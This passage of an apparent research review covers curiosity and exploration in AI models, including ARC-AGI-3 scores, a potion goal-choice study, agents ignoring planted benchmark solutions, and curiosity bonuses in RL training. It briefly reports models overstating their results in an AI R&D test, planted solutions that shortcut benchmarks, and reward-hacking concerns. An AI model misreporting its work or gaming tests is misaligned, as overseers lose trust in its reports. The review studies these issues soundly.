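| Model | Results from | Standard setup | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the two columns is mostly due to memory. GPT-6 Astra seems to have had much more trouble keeping track of what it had learned than learning it. With OpenAI's context management, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

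GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% when run at maximum effort with the developer's context management. In that run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Scores from March and September may not be strictly comparable, because the median is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described in March, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. But a change of baseline cannot explain the rise, since even doubling the baseline would have raised a score of 1% to at most 4% under the scoring formula.

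GPT-6 Astra's notes show how it explored so efficiently. It invented a compact shorthand for recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For example, in a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. These programs amounted to a full world model, and GPT-6 Astra improved them by correcting their errors, as the curious agents of the 1990s did with their own models. It received no reward for curiosity at that stage, because its weights were fixed.

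Practice on similar games may also have helped. The foundation believes that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those tasks in its reasoning, although the prompt did not contain it. Developers could also have made thousands of games like the public ones in ARC-AGI-3 for their models to practise on. The scored games are not public, though, and the designers made each one different, so a model still has to work out every game. If practice explains part of the rise, the skill is real but probably less general than a score of 100% suggests.

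Smaller teams have also built systems with this skill. The foundation runs a separate competition whose winning systems are open source and can run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. The runner-up was 1.4 percentage points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, predictable rules and goals, which the real world often lacks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI set a more open-ended task, asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better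 but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about exploration.

Results from one task cannot establish a general limit, and inventing a method takes good ideas as well as good exploration. Models have done much better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Faisal notes that ARC Prize's organisers see the same abilities in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November.

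### Choosing which potions to learn

All these tests came with a goal, even if the agent had to discover it. For their 2024 study of progress that does not yet show in performance, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues designed a game in which people choose their own goals. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions. On each turn, the player picks a potion, chooses ingredients and their order, and sees whether the flask fills. Each potion needs either two or four different ingredients from a set of four, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 24.

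Players begin with 12 practice turns on assigned potions and then have 144 turns to brew whatever they like. They then take a test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. They don't know about the test in advance and earn nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort they make to learn is largely intrinsically motivated.

Players of the game can make progress without any success. A player who has tried 11 of the 12 recipes for a potion, all of them wrong, has a success rate of zero but knows the last one must be right. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues found that this kind of hidden progress affected which potions people chose, although people differed a good deal.

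In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the game to five models and compared them with the 175 people from the earlier study. Each model played 50 times, with all its earlier turns in its context. One of the five was Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave like a person.

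The researchers measured how widely each player spread their choices with goal entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of free turns the player spent on potion i. A player who always picks the same potion has an entropy of 0, and one who divides the turns equally among all six has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79. The table gives the averages.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
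|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct on the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |

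While learning, people were wrong more often than right because they kept moving on to potions they could not yet brew. Many worked through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen. Once they had found several recipes, they tended to rehearse them in turn, and by the test they knew most of them.

By contrast, GPT-5 typically found one recipe and then brewed the same potion for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knows one of the six recipes gets. Qwen3 32B behaved much the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, usually the first on the list, but in most games it never found the recipe. Any systematic search would have found it within 24 turns, so the model lacked skill as well as variety. Its success rate while learning rose from 7% to 45% in a version of the game about acrobatic moves, although it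 still practised very few of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It repeated potions and chose hard ones about as often as people did, and it knew almost all the recipes by the time of the test. Its 50 games were much more alike than those of 50 people would be, but they show that at least one language model will learn more than it has to. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated training might lead models to choose goals the way people do.

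The other models' choices less clearly reflect a lack of curiosity. The researchers compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking (getting a reward in a way the designer did not intend), but nobody had offered GPT-5 a reward. The prompt described a game about creating potions and asked which one the model would like to create. A player who thinks the aim is to fill flasks has good reason to keep brewing a potion that works, and by that standard GPT-5 did much better than the people. The people may have become bored, or guessed that psychologists would eventually test them. To make the situations more alike, the researchers told some models that they were students taking part in a psychology study. GPT-5's average entropy fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.08, so the lack of this background does not seem to explain much of the difference.

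The amount of reasoning could matter more, since the main experiment ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. When asked to think through each choice in up to 100 words, GPT-5 raised its test score from 22% to 32% but spread its choices even less. The same instruction led Gemini to switch potions more often than people did. GPT-5 can use far more than 100 words at full effort, so its results in the main experiment are a poor guide to how it would behave with more reasoning.

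The models had also played in text, whereas people had played on a screen. To test whether this explained the difference, Molinaro and colleagues had the later GPT-5.4 play the original game on a website, with its reasoning set to medium. Its entropy was 0.30 and it scored 18% in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had already failed. These results make it less likely that the text format or minimal reasoning alone produced the narrow choices. But GPT-5.4 also had to read the screen and operate the website, and the researchers acknowledge that mistakes in doing so could look like strange choices of goal.

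The researchers also measured how strongly the models persist with a goal, using a fishing game by Holton, Grohn and colleagues. Players fill a net with one kind of animal and lose their catch if they switch to another. The score is how much better switching has to be before a player is as likely to switch as to continue, so an ideal player scores 0. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55, so all three persisted too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur scored −1.68, so it switched too readily. Low goal entropy in the potion game could therefore come partly from a general habit of repeating earlier choices, not just from indifference to learning.

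The results that depend on skill are probably out of date for newer models. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people should easily find a recipe among 24 possibilities. But skill does not determine whether a model that has found one recipe will look for the other five. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.4, so the study doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would choose to do.

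### Solutions that agents find but do not use

A model can also show a tendency to explore by looking into something it comes across during other work. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line tasks mentioned in the introduction, the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested usually came across the planted solution but used it in at most about half of all runs. They used it far less often in the other two sets of tasks. In SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, they came across the solution in 53–98% of runs and used it in 6–17%. In AppWorld, agents do everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps. The solution there was a command whose help text included the words "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

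When Engländer and colleagues added a file editor to the basic command line on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solution fell from 17.4% of runs to 11.3%. In a different agent program, it fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. The editor improved the agents' performance on the task, so the drop was not due to confusion. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, while one without it has to look around first. The model's use of the solution on SWE-Bench also rose with reasoning effort, from 0.8% at low effort to 17.4% at high effort, partly because it found the solution more often. On AppWorld, use of the solution stayed close to zero at every effort setting.

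Training also had an effect. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Cohere's Command A model on successful attempts at either AppWorld tasks or a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both versions on AppWorld.

| | Trained on AppWorld | Trained on a broader range |
|---|---|---|
| Solved an ordinary task on a single attempt | 43.8% | 34.7% |
| Solved it at least once in ten attempts | 62.0% | 64.3% |
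| Used a planted solution on a single attempt | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Used it at least once in ten attempts | 26.9% | 41.5% |

Narrow training made the model more reliable but less varied, both in how it solved tasks and in what it looked into. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the model learns to look for particular information and ignore the rest because the environment rarely contains anything unexpected in the successful attempts used for training. They expect reinforcement learning to strengthen this habit, but their experiments did not test this because they used only supervised fine-tuning. Three attempts to train the habit away failed.

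An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it would be cheating, not because the agent lacks curiosity. To look for deliberate avoidance, the researchers had another language model judge the agents' reasoning each time they saw a solution and did not use it. The judge found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent said that it preferred its own approach. But the judge had no separate category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, it put 44.6% of cases in a category for agents that mentioned the solution and then did nothing about it, and some of those agents may have had this objection without writing it down.

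The file names provide better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called "solution.sh" and 37.5% when it was called "README.md", a standard name for a file of instructions. An agent has no reason to think that opening a README is cheating, since it cannot know what the file contains until it looks. If agents ignored solutions mainly to avoid cheating, they should have used the solution much more often when it was in the README.

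The agents seem mostly to have failed to consider the file, rather than considering it and judging it irrelevant. The judge found that on SWE-Bench their reasoning did not mention the solution at all in over 96% of the cases in which they ignored it, although written reasoning is an incomplete record of what affects a model's choices. Judging the file irrelevant would also be reasonable for an ordinary README, but much less so for a command whose help text promises the complete solution. On SWE-Bench, agents used the file in only 7.0% of runs even when its name described it as the solution to this specific task, to be read first, compared with 8.4% when it was named "SOLUTION.sh".

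In another test on Terminal-Bench, the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first came across the solution and asked it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant. This raised its use of the solution from 37% of runs to 53%, so in some runs the agent had evidently overlooked something it could use. In the runs where it still didn't use the solution, it may have judged the file irrelevant or improper. When the instructions told the agent to find the file and run it, it did so 95% of the time. This shows that it was able to use the solution, but the instructions also gave it explicit permission.

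Stronger models may well exceed these rates by now, because more reasoning helped on two of the three sets of tasks and the newest models can reason for much longer. But developers now also give agents many more tools than a command line and a file editor, which could have lowered the rates. The AppWorld results show that a model can see an offer of help in almost every run, at any level of reasoning, and still carry on with its original plan.

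## Curiosity rewards in the training of language models

Engländer and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning would narrow what a model looks into, but they did not test this. There is some reason to think they are right, because RLVR can't reward an approach that the model never tries. Since 2025, researchers have added bonuses like those that helped agents explore Montezuma's Revenge, to get models to try more approaches.

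### Learning from a group of answers

The best-known algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how the algorithm works.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
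3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

The constant δ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. For a group of four answers, the formula gives these advantages:

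| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model has a 25% chance of solving a problem, 68% of groups of four will contain at least one right answer. If its chance is 1%, only 4% of groups will, and increasing the group size to 16 raises this to only 15%. The model therefore seldom learns from the problems that could improve it most, much as an agent in Montezuma's Revenge learns nothing until it happens to reach a key.

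### Entropy collapse

GRPO also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra in 20% of its answers and by drawing a diagram in 2%, and gets the rest wrong. Both methods always work, but training reinforces algebra ten times as often because the model uses it ten times as often. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the diagram may disappear as algebra becomes more likely.

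Researchers track this loss of variety with the entropy of the model's choice of next token, the same measure that Molinaro and colleagues used for the choice of potions. A model that is equally likely to pick either of two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If it picks one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Dai and colleagues describe a sharp early fall in entropy, called entropy collapse, as a widely observed problem in RLVR. A model whose entropy has collapsed writes nearly the same answer every time, so most of its groups of answers are either all right or all wrong, and it learns little more from them.

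The usual way to prevent collapse is to add a reward for high entropy. Yang and colleagues note that this fails if the reward's weight is too small. Dai and colleagues object that the reward also does not depend on what the model wrote. The entropy at each step depends only on the probabilities, so a confident mistake gets the same bonus as a confident success.

### A bonus for surprising tokens

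RLHF also makes models' outputs less varied. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts and had each write ten summaries of the same post. They measured variety as the share of word sequences that were distinct, and this share fell sharply after RLHF. Their method for restoring variety, CD-RLHF, adapts the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues.

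1. A fixed copy of the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. A small network predicts what the list will be once the next token is added.
3. The prediction error is the bonus for that token, and it shrinks as the network sees more text of the same kind.
4. The model gets the bonus only if the token was not its most likely choice, which is true of about 20% of tokens.

Chance events cause some of the prediction error in a game, but none in text generation once the token is known, because the next state is always the old text plus that token. The error arises because the small network has not yet learned how the larger one represents such a text, so the bonus works more like random network distillation than like a measure of how unpredictable the environment is.

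Sun and colleagues normalise the bonus and give it a small weight, because it would otherwise far outweigh the reward model's score. They also keep the usual penalty on the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The table gives their results for summaries.

| Model | Distinct sequences before RLHF | After RLHF | After CD-RLHF | Reward model's score, RLHF | Reward model's score, CD-RLHF |
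|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 40% | 21% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 36% | 12% | 14% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 17% | 24% | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 23% | 29% | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus recovered part of the lost variety without lowering quality, at least as measured by the reward model. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus for every token instead of only unlikely ones, Gemma-2B's summaries were no more varied and their score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

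The researchers also trained the models to follow general instructions. With the bonus, three of the four used more varied wording than before RLHF. But the answers of all four were still more alike than before RLHF by a measure of similarity in meaning, so some of the added variety was in wording rather than meaning.

### A bonus for unfamiliar failures

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply random network distillation to whole answers. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and later renamed IMAGINE, gives a large bonus to answers unlike those the predicting network has trained on.

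The researchers scored each answer as a single text, which takes much less computation than scoring it at every token and avoids a bias towards long answers. Scoring at every token means scoring every partial answer, and five answers of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens contain 2,434 of these. All five contain a partial answer of 200 tokens, but only the longest contains one of 650. The network would see far fewer long texts than short ones, so long texts would keep looking novel and the model would get rewards for rambling.

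Two rules keep the curiosity bonus from interfering with the main reward. Only wrong answers get the bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for replacing a working method with a more unusual one. The bonus is also added after GRPO has calculated the advantages. If it were added earlier, a right answer could get a negative advantage for being less novel than the wrong ones.

Under the second rule, the model also learns from groups with no right answers. All four advantages are zero before the bonus, which adds as much as 0.5 to the advantage of the most unfamiliar answer. Training then makes that answer more likely, although it is wrong. In a group with one right answer, the same bonus would raise a wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to −0.08, so the model would hardly learn to avoid it. Gao and colleagues shrink the bonus as training goes on to limit the damage.

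The researchers tested the method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the player must make 92 from 51, 86, 73 and 11. A model trained with plain GRPO kept adding and subtracting, and repeated failed combinations until it ran out of space. A model trained with the bonus also tried multiplication and solved the puzzle, whose solution is (86 − 73) × 11 − 51. The researchers picked this single example, but it shows what useful exploration would look like in a text.

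With four numbers, the bonus raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 38.7% to 47.4%, averaged over five runs, though scores varied by about 5 points between runs. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 82.5%. These results fit the expectation that bonuses help most where right answers are rare.

Gao and colleagues also report a relative gain of 22.23% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. The model's score rose from 30% to 36.67%, or from 9 to 11 of the 30 questions.

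### A bonus for the model's own surprise

The first bonus in CDE, which stands for curiosity-driven exploration, needs no extra network. It is the model's average surprise at its own answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ ln p

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave to each token. B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. B is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

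A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the size of the main reward. A wrong answer's negative reward therefore stays negative. With the bonus, unexpected right answers get more reward than expected ones. Wrong answers are also punished more when the model is confident in them, which an entropy bonus does not achieve.

The cap stops the bonus from changing the sign of the reward, but it offers less protection once GRPO has standardised the rewards within a group. Suppose all four answers are wrong and score −1, and bonuses raise their rewards to −0.90, −0.95, −0.95 and −0.95. Because GRPO uses only the relative rewards within the group, the advantages are again 1.73 and three times −0.58. The least confident wrong answer gets the same advantage as the only right answer would in another group. Adding the bonus after standardisation,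 as Gao and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

CDE's second bonus is for an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a separate network to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues train several such estimators on different samples of the model's answers. The estimators tend to disagree where they have little training data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. The researchers prove that in simple worlds this amounts to a count-based bonus. In practice, the disagreement fell during training and was larger for questions unlike the training problems, as expected.

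The first bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 2.5 points over plain GRPO on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, slightly less than the "approximately 3 points" the researchers claim. The second bonus, with 16 estimators, raised PPO's scores on the same tests by 2.7 and 2.5 points. Using two estimators added almost nothing to the average over four mathematics tests, but using four estimators worked nearly as well as using 16.

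These gains depended on removing the first bonus partway through training. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the model averaged 48.2 over the four tests, the same as with plain GRPO. When they kept it strong at first and then cut it off, the model averaged 50.6.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present early on but gradually disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse.

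### Counting in text

Dai and colleagues first tried to count how often the model used each line of reasoning. They turned every answer into a list of numbers and grouped similar lists, but most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts did not distinguish between them.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a better way to count visits in its method, MERCI. Each time the model reaches some point in an answer, a program tosses 20 coins and records 1 for heads and −1 for tails. A network then learns to predict the results from the text. Because the tosses are random, its best prediction for each coin is the average of that coin's past results for the same text. After one visit each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits the averages are closer to zero and their squares average 1/4. After n visits the squares average 1/n, so the count can be estimated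 from the network's output. The network can also recognise similar texts, which exact counting cannot do.

On its own, this bonus rewards a good deal of irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues found high values for new lines of reasoning, but also for specialised terms and for Python code in problems where the model could not run code. They therefore filter the bonus:

- Only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer count.
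- High values count only if they come in an unbroken run, for example of three tokens.
- Code, meaningless repetition and other text that does not help with the problem earn nothing.

They then compare the bonuses within each group, ignore those below average, and cap the rest at a fixed proportion of the advantage's size. If that proportion were a half, the bonus could raise an advantage of 1.73 to at most 2.60, or one of −0.58 to at most −0.29. When all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the bonus has no effect. MERCI can make a model's successes more varied, but it cannot help directly with a problem that the model has never solved.

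The table gives the average scores on AIME for the three methods. The methods used different models, so only the two scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Test | Plain GRPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-MENTOR | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| CDE | AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| CDE | AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| MERCI | AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 29.6% |
| MERCI | AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 13.4% |

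All the differences are positive, but most are smaller than one question out of 30. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A strong model solves more problems by chance and so may need less help, although its developers can also give it harder problems.

### Rewarding confidence instead of curiosity

Some researchers use "intrinsic reward" for almost the opposite of a curiosity reward. Intuitor, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the check on the final answer with a measure of the model's confidence. The reward increases as the model's next-token probabilities get further from uniform. Other methods reward low entropy directly.

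Confidence rewards are intrinsic in that they need no outside check, but they do not measure learning, novelty or control. CDE would give a larger bonus to an answer with token probabilities of 0.5 than to one with 0.9, while a confidence reward would normally favour the second. A confidence reward can still improve a model's scores, because confident answers are more often right at the start of training. But it also strengthens confident mistakes and speeds up the loss of variety that exploration bonuses are meant to prevent. It is useful only as long as more confident answers are more likely to be correct, so the calibration collapse that Dai and colleagues observed is a further reason for caution.

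### Latent learning in language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, compare language models with Tolman's rats, which learned their way around a maze before there was any food in it. In the first phase of training, the model writes answers that nobody checks, and the algorithm sets every advantage to 1, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote, right or wrong. The second phase is ordinary GRPO with rewards. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

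| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The pattern looks like Tolman's. The models improve without rewards, and once rewards are added they end up ahead of models rewarded throughout, though only by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Xiong and colleagues used 500 steps for each kind of training, so a model that went through both phases may simply have trained for longer. They also report each model's best average test score, which favours whichever model had more chances to score well.

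Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 23.0% to 64.4% without any feedback. These early gains probably came from learning to answer consistently, or in a form that the checking program accepted, and had little to do with learning mathematics. Meta had already reported a score of about 84% for this model under different test conditions, so it could solve most of the problems before the experiment began.

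Xiong and colleagues also prove that unrewarded training can improve a model, but their proof assumes much of its conclusion. They assume that the tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than an earlier version did are the better ones. If so, raising the probability of those tokens further helps. Nothing in the unrewarded phase ensures that the assumption is true.

The analogy with rats fails at the most important point, because a rat walking through a maze finds out which passages are dead ends, while a model that writes unchecked answers to mathematics problems gets no feedback from outside. Training then reinforces what the model already tends to do, which is closer to rewarding confidence than exploration. A better parallel would be a model that tries out the commands of an unfamiliar program, sees what each one does, and later uses this knowledge when someone gives it a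 task.

### Does RLVR add abilities or sharpen old ones?

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, exploration bonuses might be a way to take it further. Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each answer has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving problem A and a 1% chance of solving problem B before training, and that RLVR raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

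| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve both problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with RLVR to their base models (the same models before RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To check whether such successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read a base model's right answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had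 solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They conclude that RLVR made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, and call for better exploration.

Researchers at Nvidia soon challenged this with ProRL, a much longer course of RLVR on a wider range of tasks. Their small model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, so the earlier experiments may have stopped too soon or covered too few kinds of tasks.

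Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 is the wrong evidence. If a model gets one of eight training answers right, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise this figure, but it makes the model less varied, which may stop it solving other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of problems, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the set raised average pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

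In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because GRPO compares answers within a group and these all get the same score. Chen and colleagues score wrong answers −1. If training uses that score without the comparison, it makes the failed approaches less likely and all others more likely, so the model explores without a bonus for novelty.

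Their experiments are good evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but weaker evidence that it creates new abilities. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256. When a model seems to gain the ability to solve a problem, training may only have raised a small chance that it already had.

Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed what a model was likely to write but did not reshape how it internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since the first concerns reasoning features in general and the second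 concerns a particular kind of error.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. A model that gets each step of a solution right 70% of the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed in about 12% of attempts. Training has then, in practice, given the model a new ability, even though it already had the skills needed for each step.

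A model still needs some correct answers to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recounts a proof that a family of reinforcement learning algorithms cannot make progress on a problem that the base model never solves. The survey concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sharpens abilities the model already has and may add new ones near the edge of what it can do.

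If exploration bonuses extend the range of problems a model can solve, they should raise pass@k above the base model's. MERCI's results are mixed. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3% for the base model, 50.0% after plain GRPO and 60.0% after GRPO with the bonus (16, 15 and 18 of 30 questions). On a test of writing queries for unfamiliar databases, pass@16 fell from 94.6% to 82.9% after plain GRPO, and adding the bonus raised it to only 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

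### Varied text or discovery?

A sceptic could say that these bonuses have little to do with curiosity, because a model that writes an answer to itself learns nothing about the world. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that in such tasks the model already knows exactly how its environment will respond, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. Its world model therefore cannot improve, whereas the curious agents of the 1990s were rewarded for improving theirs.

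The best reply is that a model can know the rules without knowing everything that follows from them, just as a chess player who knows every rule can still discover a winning move. The model that tried multiplication in Countdown did not know beforehand that 13 × 11 − 51 makes 92. It also did not know which approach the checking program would reward, and MERCI's count is meant to estimate this uncertainty about reward. Exploration of this kind can therefore lead to discoveries, though not about an environment.

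But that reply supports exploration, whereas the bonuses reward unfamiliar text whether or not the model has learned anything by writing it. A proof in odd wording can get as large a bonus as a proof by a new method. Gao and colleagues' networks are very small, with a single unit in the last layer, so they probably respond to fairly crude features of an answer. MERCI needed filters because unfiltered bonuses went to useless code, and CD-RLHF changed the wording of the models' answers more than the meaning. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether curiosity rewards can guide models in open-ended writing without encouraging them to game the reward.

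The gains in mathematics suggest that unfamiliar text sometimes contains a new idea. A useful control would give bonuses of the same size to randomly chosen answers. If these worked as well as curiosity bonuses, the benefit would come from disturbing the training rather than from seeking novelty. This control is especially important for Qwen models, which all three mathematics methods used. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points.

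These experiments also measured how well the models did on assigned tasks, or how varied their answers were, so they are evidence about skill rather than a tendency to explore. To test for that tendency, models trained with and without a bonus could play the potion game of Molinaro and colleagues, in which players gain nothing by learning more recipes. If the model trained with the bonus looked for the other five recipes anyway, it would have acquired a habit of exploring that continues after the bonus is removed.

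## Agents that choose their own goals with the help of language models

Exploration bonuses encourage a model to try unfamiliar answers to questions that someone else has chosen. An autotelic agent, named from the Greek for "self" and "goal", generates its own goals, chooses among them and scores its own success (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

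In their definition, a goal combines a representation of what the agent is trying to bring about, such as the sentence "put the cup on the shelf", with a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function and the agent sees only the resulting rewards. An autotelic agent has to supply its own progress function. This is close to Juechems and Summerfield's account of people, in which reaching a goal is rewarding because the person has adopted it.

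Whether an agent is autotelic depends on where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Colas and colleagues point out that engineers can often make an ordinary agent autotelic by moving the goal-generating program inside it. The goals then count as the agent's own, although its behaviour may not have changed.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent with many possible goals needs a way to decide which to practise. Suppose a robot practises three goals for a while, then compares its success rate on each before and after the practice.

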